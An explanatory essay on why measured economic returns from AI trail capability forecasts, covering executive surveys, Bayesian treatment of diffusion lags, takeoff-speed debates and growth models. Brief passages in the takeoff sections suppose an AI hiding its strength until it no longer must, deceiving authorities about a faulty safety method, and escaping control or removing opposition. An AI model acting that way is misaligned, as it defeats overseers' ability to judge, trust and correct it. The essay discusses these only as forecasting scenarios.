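# How to interpret missing economic returns from AI capabilities

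## What was forecast, what counts as a return, and the possible explanations

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from very large collections of text, code and images, and produces new text, code or images on request. Its best-known products are chatbots such as ChatGPT, which the company OpenAI released in late 2022, and Claude, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Judging by test results, these systems can already do a good deal of the work that people are paid to do, and forecasters expect them to do much more of it soon. The gains economists have measured, in profits or in output per hour, are smaller or later than those results and forecasts suggest. Some people take this gap as evidence that the systems are weaker than they look, while others see it as the ordinary delay before a major technology produces economic returns.

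AI capability is usually measured by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, most often 50%. Task length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known series of these measurements. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reviews the year's evidence on when AI might match people across the board. It reported in July 2026 that the best models often finish tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, which is about as far as METR's tasks can measure.

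The economic finding comes from a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that teams at three central banks and an Australian university asked them all the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026, and that 69% of businesses reported using AI. Yet about nine in ten executives had seen no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years, according to *ИИ может добавлять работы*, an article on the research in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

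The contrast is a little unfair. The executives were looking back over three years, but the coding agents (AI programs that carry out a long series of steps on their own) that won over many sceptical programmers only took off in December 2025, when the survey was already under way. The survey also recorded the executives' impressions and did not measure their firms' output.

The capability figure needs as much care. Progress is certainly fast. Wiblin puts the doubling time of METR's horizon at about four months since mid-2024, and Anthropic says that Claude writes 80% of the company's code. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a staff paper from the US Federal Reserve, counts the recent apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, among the signs that AI is speeding up research. But METR's tasks are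 mostly tidy software problems with clear instructions, which is the work AI does best. METR bases its scale on the times of people who were new to each codebase, and Wiblin thinks that someone who knew it well might in some cases need a tenth as long. METR's rule of thumb is that a model with a 50% success rate always succeeds on about a third of the tasks at that level of difficulty, sometimes succeeds on another third, and never succeeds on the rest. A second try therefore won't necessarily work, and an employer can't hand over a whole job to a model that unreliable.

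### The two links in an economic forecast

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20% within five years. The Wharton Budget Model, an academic model of the US economy, projects that AI will raise GDP by just 1.5% by 2035. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites both and points out that any number of this kind is a joint forecast. It combines a capability forecast, which predicts what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, with a conversion claim, the often unstated assumption that a given capability will produce a given economic return within a given time. When the return fails to appear, either the capability forecast or the conversion claim may have been wrong.

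In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) imagined that self-driving vehicles would reduce the number of drivers the United States needs from 3.5 million to 1.5 million. Private employment outside farming was 122 million, so the same output would need only 120 million workers. Output per worker would rise by 1.7% (122/120), or 0.17 percentage points a year over ten years. The capability forecast in this example is that vehicles can drive themselves. The productivity gain also depends on conversion, which requires firms to buy the vehicles and regulators to allow them within those ten years. If conversion took thirty years, the same vehicles would add less than 0.06 points a year, which would be very hard to detect in national statistics.

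The European Central Bank's estimates also depend on how quickly firms adopt AI. According to *ЕЦБ предупреждава*, a Bulgarian news report from Vesti.bg, the bank's vice-president Boris Vujčić said in a speech that fast and wide adoption could add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to euro-area productivity growth over the next decade. Slower adoption would add about half that.

Karger and colleagues tried to separate the links with a survey. They wrote slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030, and asked respondents how likely each was and what the economy would look like under it. They told respondents that the scenarios described what AI systems could do, not how widely people used them. An ability counted as achieved only if an AI system could match people on cost and reliability. Economists on average gave a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid progress. Even so, the median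 respondent in every group expected GDP growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-run forecasts. In the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, economists still expected growth of no more than 3.5%.

The researchers also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they had different views of how fast AI would advance. Some of this may be an artefact of the method. Each scenario bundles research, robotics and much else, so two people who accept the same scenario may still picture different capabilities. Those differences would have to be large to overturn the result, though. People can therefore agree about how capable AI will be and still expect very different returns.

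### Four kinds of return, and the one in dispute

An economic return is a measured gain from AI use. Writers apply the term to at least four quantities, which don't necessarily rise and fall together.

Developers' revenue is what companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic earn by selling AI. It is already large. Wiblin puts Anthropic's run rate (a recent month's revenue scaled up to a year) at $47 billion in May 2026. But this revenue is a cost to the buyers. If an insurer pays $1 million a year for an AI system and saves the same amount in staff time, the developer's revenue goes up by $1 million and the insurer's profit doesn't change.

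Whether the firms using AI profit from it is therefore a separate question, and the evidence has been less encouraging. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by the consultancy McKinsey that more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings, although many respondents credited AI with lower costs in particular departments. Profit can also understate the gain from AI. If every insurer buys the same system and competition forces premiums down, policyholders get the savings.

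Labour productivity is output per hour worked. In the standard accounting, its growth has two parts:

growth in output per hour = growth in TFP + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour)

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Economists calculate it as a remainder, so it includes any errors in the other terms as well as the effect of better technology. AI can raise private profits while barely changing either measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted that two of the most profitable early uses of AI were targeting online adverts and automated financial trading, and in both, much of one firm's gain is another firm's loss.

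GDP, an economy's total output, can grow before users gain anything. A data centre adds to GDP during construction, whether or not anyone later does useful work with it. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, estimate that AI-related investment contributed meaningfully to US growth from 2025 through the first quarter of 2026, though imported computer equipment offset much of it in some quarters. Conversely, GDP may hardly grow if people respond to higher productivity by working fewer hours. A technology can also raise the level of output without making growth permanently faster. Baily and colleagues give the example of the light bulb, which raised productivity growth while workplaces were installing it. Once they all had it, growth returned to its earlier trend, with output per hour at a permanently higher level.

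AI is clearly producing some returns in late 2026. Carollo and colleagues find that AI revenue, adoption and investment are all growing fast, but they find little effect on aggregate productivity or the labour market. They attribute the recent pickup in US productivity mostly to causes older than generative AI. The economist Alex Imas reads the national figures differently. He originally wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that gains on individual tasks were not yet visible in the aggregate, but changed his view in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports a newer preliminary figure, a gain of 2.1% over the year, which does not separate AI from everything else that affects output.

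Surveys of firms don't quite agree on whether AI has raised productivity. Unlike the four-country survey, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that American executives reported positive effects. However, measured gains lagged perceived ones, and use of AI was widespread but shallow. The returns still missing are clear rises in ordinary firms' profits and in economy-wide productivity that economists can agree to credit to the use of AI.

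### Six explanations for the gap

Economists faced a similar puzzle in the 1980s, when Robert Solow remarked that computers were not showing up in the productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in a paper first circulated in 2017, thought the same thing was happening with machine learning. The technology was advancing quickly, but US labour productivity growth had fallen from 2.8% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3% in 2005–2016. They considered four explanations.

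The simplest explanation was false hopes, meaning that the optimists were wrong about the technology. The second was mismeasurement, meaning that the gains had already arrived but statisticians were failing to count them. The paper gave two reasons to doubt that this accounted for much. Several studies using different methods had found otherwise, and earlier technologies had also brought benefits that GDP left out. The third explanation was concentrated distribution and rent dissipation, in which a few firms capture the gains and firms waste much of the value fighting over them. The last was implementation lags. It takes time to build enough of a new technology to affect a whole economy, and more time to invent the working methods that go with it.

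They preferred the lags, partly because this explanation is consistent with both the technologists' hopes and the poor statistics, but reconciling the two isn't evidence that the explanation is true. They also showed that one decade's productivity growth barely predicts the next decade's, with past growth accounting for under 1% of the variation in labour productivity growth. Slow past growth is therefore little reason for pessimism, but that would be equally true if the technology were about to disappoint.

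Since 2017 the question has shifted towards what AI systems can do. The four categories are too coarse for that question, and a list of six works better.

| Explanation | What would be true | Nearest explanation in the 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong capability forecast | AI systems cannot do what forecasters said they would do by now | False hopes |
| Hidden deficiency | Systems lack an ability that paid work requires and that the usual tests do not reveal | False hopes |
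| Limited value | The capability is real and in use but adds little, because other steps in production hold output back | False hopes, and part of concentrated distribution |
| Diffusion lag | Systems can do something useful, but wide and effective use takes time | Implementation lags |
| Mismeasurement | Gains exist, but the statistics miss them or record them elsewhere | Mismeasurement |
| Withheld capability | A developer has built an ability but does not sell it, or sells it only to a few | None |

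The main change is to the "false hopes" explanation, which combined several kinds of disappointment, as the 2017 paper's historical examples show. Fusion power had been forecast as twenty years away for sixty years, and engineers had still not delivered it. Supersonic passenger jets did fly, but airlines gave them up. Someone who looked only at the economic returns would see two failures and could easily conclude that neither machine could be built.

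A hidden deficiency is harder to spot than either, because the forecast appears to have come true. A model might pass every tidy software test and still fail to keep track of what a client wants as that changes over several months. Under the limited-value explanation, nothing is wrong with the model. Soto and colleagues observe that a 10% improvement on one task need not bring a proportional gain for the firm if the bottleneck is elsewhere. For example, a programmer who writes code faster may only send more of it to a colleague who has no more time to check it.

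The table has no separate row for concentrated distribution. When firms use AI mainly to outbid one another, the capability and the use are both real, but the total gain is small. This case is closest to limited value, though the cause is rivalry rather than a bottleneck.

Withheld capability is the main addition to the explanations in the 2017 paper, which discussed how long firms would take to adopt machine learning but assumed that they could get access to it. That assumption is less safe now. Vujčić pointed out in his speech that a US export-control directive in June 2026 had made Anthropic suspend access to two of its advanced models for customers in Europe and elsewhere. The restriction came from a government rather than the developer, but the effect on returns is the same, since a model earns little while few people are allowed to use it.

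Several of these explanations can hold at once, even inside one firm. Suppose a law firm buys an AI system to draft its court filings. The system sometimes misses a precedent that an experienced lawyer would have caught, so somebody has to read every draft. The partners need a year to reorganise the work around the system, and the number of cases that come to trial still depends on the court's calendar. A better model might eliminate the missed precedents within months, but the reorganisation would still take most of the year and the court's calendar would stay the same.

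## How much missing returns can prove

A missing return counts against a view only if the return was likely by now under that view. If national productivity figures for 2026 look ordinary, someone who expected AI to raise productivity by 2025 has a reason to change their mind, but someone who expected this by 2040 does not.

The likelihood ratio measures how strong that reason is. It is how much more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, says how to use it:

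odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

Even odds mean a 50% belief in each of two explanations, and odds of two to one mean 67% and 33%.

### A worked example

This example uses made-up numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. Suppose a company has sold an AI system for three years and nobody has measured any return from it. An observer considers two explanations and initially gives each a 50% probability.

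If the system has a hidden deficiency, returns won't appear until the developer supplies the missing ability. If the developer hasn't done so yet, the probability of three years without returns is 1.

Under diffusion lag, the system is good enough, but returns arrive after a delay of unknown length. Assume the delay follows an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of returns arriving next month is the same however long everyone has already waited. If the median delay is m years, then

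probability of no returns after t years = 2^(−t/m)

If the median lag is five years, the probability of three years without returns is 2^(−3/5), or about 0.66. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.66 to 1, and belief in the lag falls from 50% to 0.66/(0.66 + 1), or about 40%. If the median lag is two years, the probability is about 0.35, and belief in the lag falls to about 26%.

These are modest changes for three years without returns. Bringing belief down to 10% would take almost sixteen years without returns if the median delay is five years, and a little over six if it is two. The answer depends heavily on the median delay, which people disagree about.

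An observer who can't choose between the two medians can give each half the weight. The probability of seeing no returns in three years, if there is a lag, is then about 0.51. Belief in the lag falls to 34%, and the five-year median's share of the remaining weight rises from half to 65%. Anyone who still believes in a lag after three years without returns should expect a longer one than they did at the start.

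The calculation doesn't determine the starting probability. Someone who initially gives a five-year lag an 80% probability ends up at about 73%, while a sceptic who agrees about the likelihood ratio could end up at 20%.

Waiting longer can't separate explanations that predict the same returns. If bottlenecks elsewhere in production hold output back (the limited-value explanation), missing returns are about as probable as they are under hidden deficiency. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is therefore close to 1, and would remain so after ten years. Telling them apart takes different evidence, such as tests of the system on the work itself.

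### New models and small returns

The example assumed that the system had been available for three years. If it has been available for only six months, the probability of seeing no returns yet is 0.93 with a median lag of five years and 0.84 with a median lag of two. Their absence then lowers belief in the lag only slightly, from 50% to 48% or 46%. The four-country survey of executives is therefore very weak evidence about the coding agents that took off while it was under way.

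A claim that the newest AI model is good enough to produce economic returns can be tested only by what happens after its release. New models come out every few months, so people who attribute missing returns to a lag can argue that the wait starts over with each one. But if someone made the same claim about the previous two models and was wrong, those failures are evidence about how well that person judges when a model is ready.

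Firms may also delay returns themselves by dropping half-finished projects whenever a better model comes out. This makes no difference in the formula above, which assumes an exponential delay, so a firm that has waited two years is no closer to success than one that started yesterday. But real projects make progress over time. If retraining staff and rewriting procedures takes exactly two years, a firm that starts again every year with a new model never finishes. Three years without returns are then certain under the lag too, and belief in it stays at 50%. This version of the lag can still be tested, because if it is right, firms that stuck with an older model should be ahead of those that kept switching.

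Returns may also be small rather than zero, which is closer to the situation in 2026. The observer then needs a probability for each possible result under each explanation. The table gives invented probabilities as an example.

| Result after three years | Probability under hidden deficiency | Probability under diffusion lag | Belief in the lag afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No returns | 50% | 20% | 29% |
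| Small returns | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Large returns | 0% | 30% | 100% |

A deficient system can still earn small returns by saving its users some time, and a fully capable system that spreads slowly will also earn little at first. With these numbers, small returns should not change the observer's estimate of which explanation is right. The trend in returns is more informative than their level. Under a lag, returns should keep growing as more firms finish reorganising, whereas under a deficiency they should level off once firms have found the tasks that the system can do.

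### What gradual and sudden theories of AI progress predict

People who study the long-run risks of AI have argued about this kind of evidence for years, mostly in debates about takeoff speed. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. According to AI Impacts' summary, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

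*Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be much faster than current growth.

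Christiano's main argument is that people can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology somewhat earlier, and that a slightly worse version of very powerful AI would still be extremely valuable. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano reasons that somebody else could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that could only transform the economy, and made enormous profits for those six months. Developers are also trying to make their systems useful, so they are unlikely to miss easy improvements for long.

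If takeoff is slow, economic effects should be obvious before transformative AI arrives (roughly, AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did). The definition of slow takeoff gives the order of events but no dates, so ordinary growth in 2026 doesn't refute it. Ordinary growth does count against a slow takeoff that produces transformative AI in the next year or two, since most of a four-year doubling of output would still have to happen first.

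How much it counts against that combination depends on how long the intermediate stage lasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes researcher Tom Davidson's forecast of gradual but quick progress, in which about three years pass between AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. If the median delay were five years, as in the worked example, returns would have only a 34% chance of appearing within those three years. Christiano would object to applying that delay to future AI, because he expects AI to become quicker to deploy as it becomes more powerful. But someone who believes in gradual progress needs an assumption like his before missing returns can provide much evidence.

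Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, said in a debate with Christiano about the essay that he expected world GDP to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He gave several reasons, which would have different implications for how to interpret missing returns.

One reason is regulation. He pointed out that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the time goes to getting permission to sell it, so designing one in an hour would gain almost nothing. An AI that could build houses would face the same laws that stop people from building them. On this account, the capability is real, but regulation blocks the returns until some AI is powerful enough to get around it.

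He also expects thresholds in the technology itself. In a nuclear pile, each generation of neutrons sets off the next. If each neutron produces 0.999 successors on average, the reaction dies out. If it produces 1.001, the reaction grows without limit, even though the two piles are almost identical. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. If AI has a threshold of this kind, today's systems could lack something decisive and still be close to having it. The missing returns would then be due to a real deficiency, but they wouldn't show that it will last.

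Astral Codex Ten adds, from Yudkowsky's side of the argument, that an AI with hostile aims might pretend to be weaker than it is until it no longer had to. The economic data would look the same if the AI really were that weak.

Christiano thought the appeal to regulation was too broad. Factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment all have room for improvement, and he doubted that the whole world would refuse to build them. This seems right, within limits. Strict housing laws can explain why AI hasn't made houses cheaper, but not why it hasn't shown up in a software company's accounts.

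If regulation does block most of the gains, GDP is the wrong measure of AI capabilities. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, a short forum post, makes this point and proposes a new term for a world with very strong AI tools that don't make everybody rich. A commenter suggested looking for other measures and asked which ones would have shown computers replacing typists, since GDP did not. One such measure is presumably the number of people employed as typists.

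### When an absence of returns supports a theory

Each additional year of ordinary growth favors Yudkowsky's view only over the views of people who expected something else by then.

In another illustrative calculation, transformative AI may be near or distant, and its arrival may be gradual or sudden, with each of the four combinations given a probability of 25%. Suppose that ordinary growth today has a probability of 20% if transformative AI is near and gradual, because its effects should already be visible, and 100% in the other three cases. Observing ordinary growth makes the near and gradual case less likely, which lowers the probability that transformative AI is near from 50% to 37.5% and raises the probability that its arrival will be sudden from 50% to 62.5%.

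The whole rise comes from the near-and-gradual combination becoming less likely. If the observer had known from the start that transformative AI was fifty years away, both theories would have predicted ordinary growth today, and observing it would have supported neither. The same observation should therefore lead someone convinced that progress is gradual to conclude that transformative AI is further off, and someone convinced that transformative AI is near to conclude that it will arrive suddenly.

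A theory that allows almost any outcome also gets little support from the one that happens. Christiano said that he expected the value of Codex, OpenAI's early programming assistant, to start at less than $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be entitled to much surprise if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it improved greatly in two and programmers adopted it everywhere. That may have been an honest statement of what he knew, but a forecaster who spreads belief evenly over ten outcomes gives each of them 10%, and when one happens, the odds shift by a factor of five toward a rival who gave it 50%. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept describing past developments as victories for his view without having said in advance what he expected.

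Yudkowsky replied, in effect, that his confident beliefs are about what happens after AI passes the threshold, and that the years before it are hard to predict. A theory can be true and still predict little about those earlier years, but then its holder can't claim credit for how they turn out.

Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of their conversation looking for something to bet on, without agreeing on anything. One candidate was spending on AI research. Christiano imagined it reaching trillions of dollars, with revenues probably in the trillions too, and Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Yudkowsky also said that 10% growth in world output, if it clearly came from AI being everywhere, would look like the start of Christiano's forecast coming true. He suggested that income from Codex would favour his own view if it grew in jumps instead of along a smooth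 exponential, but they never settled how to measure the difference. Some months later they did make a bet, but it was on how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, not on economic returns.

Christiano is less certain of a slow takeoff than the debate makes him sound. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, so even on his view, missing economic returns offer limited reassurance.

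### Kokotajlo's case against watching GDP

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued against judging AI's progress by economic growth. He had heard people argue that a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 implied nearly a 50% chance of 8% world growth by 2025, and he thought this reasoning was wrong. World growth in 2025 was far below 8%, so anyone who accepted the reasoning should now think transformative AI by 2032 very unlikely.

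He argues that the date that matters for AI risk is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger, which could come years before any catastrophe. AI capabilities would cause both the point of no return and faster economic growth, each after a delay. The two may require different capabilities and have different delays, so there is no particular reason to expect growth to come first. He compares using GDP to predict AI with extrapolating global temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

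His essay lists nine ways the point of no return could come first, the last being "unknown unknowns". Growth stays ordinary in these scenarios for different reasons.

In some of them AI isn't yet good enough or cheap enough for most paid work. The skills needed to win in politics or war may be easier to develop than those needed to speed up a whole economy. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might think its advice well worth the price. All the important skills might also arrive together, so that AI goes very quickly from doing everything badly to doing everything well.

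In other scenarios, economically useful AI exists but there hasn't been time to use it. Speeding up the world economy means designing new products, testing them, building factories and competing with established companies. Conquest can take less time; Kokotajlo notes that Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI might not need conquest if its developers had used a faulty safety method. It would only have to help persuade the authorities that the method had worked, and many important people would already be saying so. A company that dismissed the risks could use much weaker AI to persuade the authorities of the same thing. AI tools for persuasion could also damage public reasoning so badly that governments never dealt with the problem. Or research tools could improve so fast that something dangerous existed before earlier, profitable inventions had spread.

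Rival superpowers might also withhold their best AI research from the market. Finally, destruction may be easier than growth. Kokotajlo says dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could accelerate the world economy.

Kokotajlo gives no probabilities for his nine scenarios. Nine aren't better evidence than two if each is very unlikely, and most of these need AI that is hostile, or people who are reckless with it. He says that the arguments aren't conclusive and that growth could accelerate years before the point of no return. But he claims only that growth and the point of no return are loosely connected, and a few plausible scenarios are enough to support that.

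He also cites a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the world's oceans. In his view, it was already too late for anyone else to change which culture would dominate. Yet the Industrial Revolution is usually dated from about 1760, and world economic growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Someone watching only world output would have noticed the change long after it was settled.

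Kokotajlo warns against relying on this comparison. It isn't clear what would correspond to an AI escaping its makers' control, and he suggests that the internet might correspond better to the sailing ships, and AI to the steam engine. World output is also a crude measure for the period. Population estimates suggest that Britain was growing unusually fast before 1700, so an observer who followed the leading countries might have had some warning. The precedent shows that a decisive shift in power can come before a worldwide economic boom, but not that it would come before every economic sign.

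Kokotajlo answers three objections, and his answers differ in strength.

One objection is that every measure is imperfect and GDP is at least easy to observe. He replies that a vague definition of the right thing is better than a precise definition of the wrong thing. This is reasonable for someone planning how to reduce AI risk, but it is less useful for judging whether a forecast has failed, because a vague forecast is hard to prove wrong.

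Kokotajlo largely accepts the objection that major commercial uses would probably come before the point of no return. A critic could then look at the stock-market value of the leading AI companies, which he agrees would be a much better guide than GDP. This is a substantial concession, because his case against GDP depends largely on how long it takes to change a whole economy, and investors can bid up a company's shares long before the economy changes.

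The last objection is that there are many more ways to be useful than ways to cause a disaster, so useful AI should come first. Kokotajlo replies that growth might accelerate only after AI had automated, say, 30% of the tasks people do, and by then it might well be able to cause at least one kind of disaster. That may be true of GDP growth, but AI would have to automate 5% of tasks before it automated 30%, and the firms using it should notice the savings even if they didn't show up in GDP. His argument is therefore a much better defense of a forecast of short timelines against ordinary GDP figures than against years of poor results at the firms using AI.

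He gives an example in which even those results could mislead. A government takes over a country's main computing centres and builds an AI that is as intelligent as a person but costs $10,000 for each hour it thinks. Few businesses would pay that, so the economy would change only after costs fell. The AI could still be clever enough to get rid of its opposition.

### When "deployment is imminent" can't be wrong

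Each of these delays is possible, so it is easy to cite one whenever returns fail to appear. Someone can say that regulators were slow, that firms were still reorganising (which can lower measured productivity for a while), or that the best model wasn't on sale. An appeal to delay becomes unfalsifiable if the person making it would have found the absence of returns equally unsurprising in any year. The probability of seeing no returns is then 1 at any date, as it is under hidden deficiency, so no amount of waiting can count against the claim. For the same reason, a year without returns can't favour it over hidden deficiency.

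A forecaster can consistently say that returns are "about two years away" for several years running. If the delay is exponential with a median of two years, the median remaining wait is still two years however much time has passed, assuming returns are coming at all. But the forecaster should become less confident in that assumption. Starting from 50%, their confidence should fall to 26% after three years without returns and 11% after six. Someone who repeats the forecast in 2028 with the confidence they had in 2022 is ignoring the six years without returns.

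To make a claim of imminent deployment testable, its holder has to state in advance:

- **Which return.** A forecast of developers' revenue says little about their customers' profits.
- **How large.** Some firm somewhere will always report a success.
- **By when, counting from which model.** Otherwise each new release becomes an excuse to start again.

"AI agents will soon transform insurance" meets none of these conditions. A claim that meets them all might be that, by the end of 2028, insurers who adopted a particular 2026 model will handle 20% more claims per hour of staff time than similar insurers who didn't. Whoever makes the claim should also give a probability. If they say 80% and the gain doesn't appear, someone who began at even odds between that view and hidden deficiency should lower their belief in the view to about 17%. If they say only 10%, the same failure lowers it to 47%,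 but someone who says 10% isn't predicting that the gain is imminent.

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, is a fair attempt at stating such things beforehand. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, and describes a fast path and a slow path towards it. On the fast path, major progress should appear on many indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. The indicators include wide adoption of agents that pursue a goal for hours, use beyond early adopters, continued rapid growth in spending on data centres, and at least one fundamentally new technique each year. Several would be hard to score, since "widespread adoption" has no number attached. But the essay does give dates, and it would count slow, unreliable progress on several indicators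 as "strong evidence that AGI is not around the corner".

The essay also separates excuses that are often lumped together. If regulation or entrenched interests keep AI out of an industry, missing returns there aren't necessarily evidence of what AI can or can't do, as long as the same barriers don't slow the development of AI itself. Inertia is a less convincing excuse, because a really flexible system should be able to adapt to a firm's existing work, as a new employee does, without the firm having to reorganise first. If firms are free to use AI and can afford it, but still find it too much trouble to fit in, that is some evidence that the system lacks an ability the work requires.

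## Economic reasons why capability can run ahead of returns

When firms find AI too hard to integrate, the system may be at fault, but economists also have reasons to expect small or late returns from AI that works well. The tasks it does may be a small part of the economy, or the tasks it can't do may hold back everything else. Firms may also need years to reorganise before they see a gain. Economists have modelled each of these effects, so we can ask how large the shortfall should be.

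### Small shares of a large economy

Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth economics, relates an improvement in one activity to the productivity of the whole economy. For small improvements,

gain in TFP ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saving in that share

If handling insurance claims makes up 1% of the economy and AI makes it 20% cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.2%. Insurers may benefit a lot, but the gain would be too small to notice in the national accounts.

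*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses the theorem to estimate AI's effect over ten years. It multiplies two earlier estimates to get the share of the economy affected. A critical essay, *contra acemoglu on ai*, traces both to their sources. The first estimate is that about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, meaning roughly that AI could do them or speed them up. The second is that firms could profitably automate about 23% of those tasks. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of the economy (0.20 × 0.23).

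Acemoglu's draft of April 2024 put the total gain at no more than 0.71%, which implies an average cost saving of about 15% (0.71/4.6). If labour makes up 57% of the cost of these tasks, this equals a 27% saving in labour. He then lowered the ceiling to 0.55%, because the early experiments had studied tasks that are easy to learn and later uses of AI would include harder ones.

These are totals for the decade. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) pointed out that 0.71% over ten years is only about 0.07% a year, and the blogger would have found a figure ten times larger plausible. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned several of Acemoglu's empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year.

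The estimates can differ widely because they depend on what share of tasks is exposed to AI and what share of those tasks firms can profitably automate. If firms could profitably automate all the exposed tasks instead of 23% of them, the ten-year gain would be about 3%. If half of all tasks were exposed as well, it would be nearly 8%. The formula is the least controversial part of the estimate, and *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025) builds on the same two factors.

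The main criticism is that Acemoglu's calculation omits too much. *contra acemoglu on ai* objects that the paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could affect it. The calculation excludes new kinds of work, new products and faster research. It also holds AI's abilities fixed over a ten-year forecast, using an exposure estimate from 2023, well before coding agents took off in late 2025. The estimate is therefore partly a pessimistic forecast of AI's capabilities.

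This criticism matters more for the 2030s than for the returns missing so far, because a new technology's share of the economy is smallest in its first years. At Acemoglu's figure of 0.07% a year, AI's contribution would be too small to see in national statistics even if every system worked perfectly. If his numbers are right, ordinary national productivity growth is almost no evidence that the systems have a hidden deficiency.

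### Weak links

Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes. If AI makes some tasks almost free, the gain depends on how easily the economy can use more of those tasks in place of others.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is zero, tasks are needed in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is below one, every task is essential, and output stays finite even with unlimited amounts of some tasks. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold output back "weak links".

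Suppose a firm has ten equally important tasks, with one worker on each, and σ is 0.5. Its output is then

output = 10 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₀)

where each x is the amount of one task done. If every x is 1, output is 1. Now AI does three of the tasks in unlimited quantities for nothing. Their three terms fall to zero, and output rises to 10/7, or 1.43. Making 30% of the work free has raised output by 43%.

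The general formula, if nothing else changes, is

new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the free tasks' share of total cost. Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3, which reduces the gain in this example to about 17%. Software is around 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ were 0.5, and by less than 1% if it were 0.3. They also consider AI that does half of all paid labour, roughly every task a person could do remotely at a computer. That is a third of GDP, and making it free would raise output by only 18%.

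These estimates assume that nothing else changes, which makes a big difference. In the ten-task firm, three workers now have nothing to do. If they moved to the other seven tasks and did them equally well, output would rise to 10/4.9, a gain of 104% instead of 43%. The same change to the remote-work example would raise the gain from 18% to about 78%. That is an upper limit, since accountants can't quickly retrain as electricians. But it means the gains are small partly because workers stay where they are, and this effect should shrink over time.

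Part of the evidence for a low σ comes from computers. Chips now hold 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, yet computers' share of US business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. The price of computing fell faster than firms found uses for more of it, as the weak-links model predicts. Jones and Tonetti also cite studies that put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7, and argue that σ must be even lower.

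Their history of automation is less certain. They estimate that US TFP growth from 1950 to 2023 would have been 87% lower if businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950. Improving the machines that do a fixed set of tasks soon stops helping much, so growth depends on automating more tasks. But they asked ChatGPT when each task was automated. If its answers overstate the pace of automation by a factor of two, the minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their talk a month earlier, puts automation's share of past growth at only "around half".

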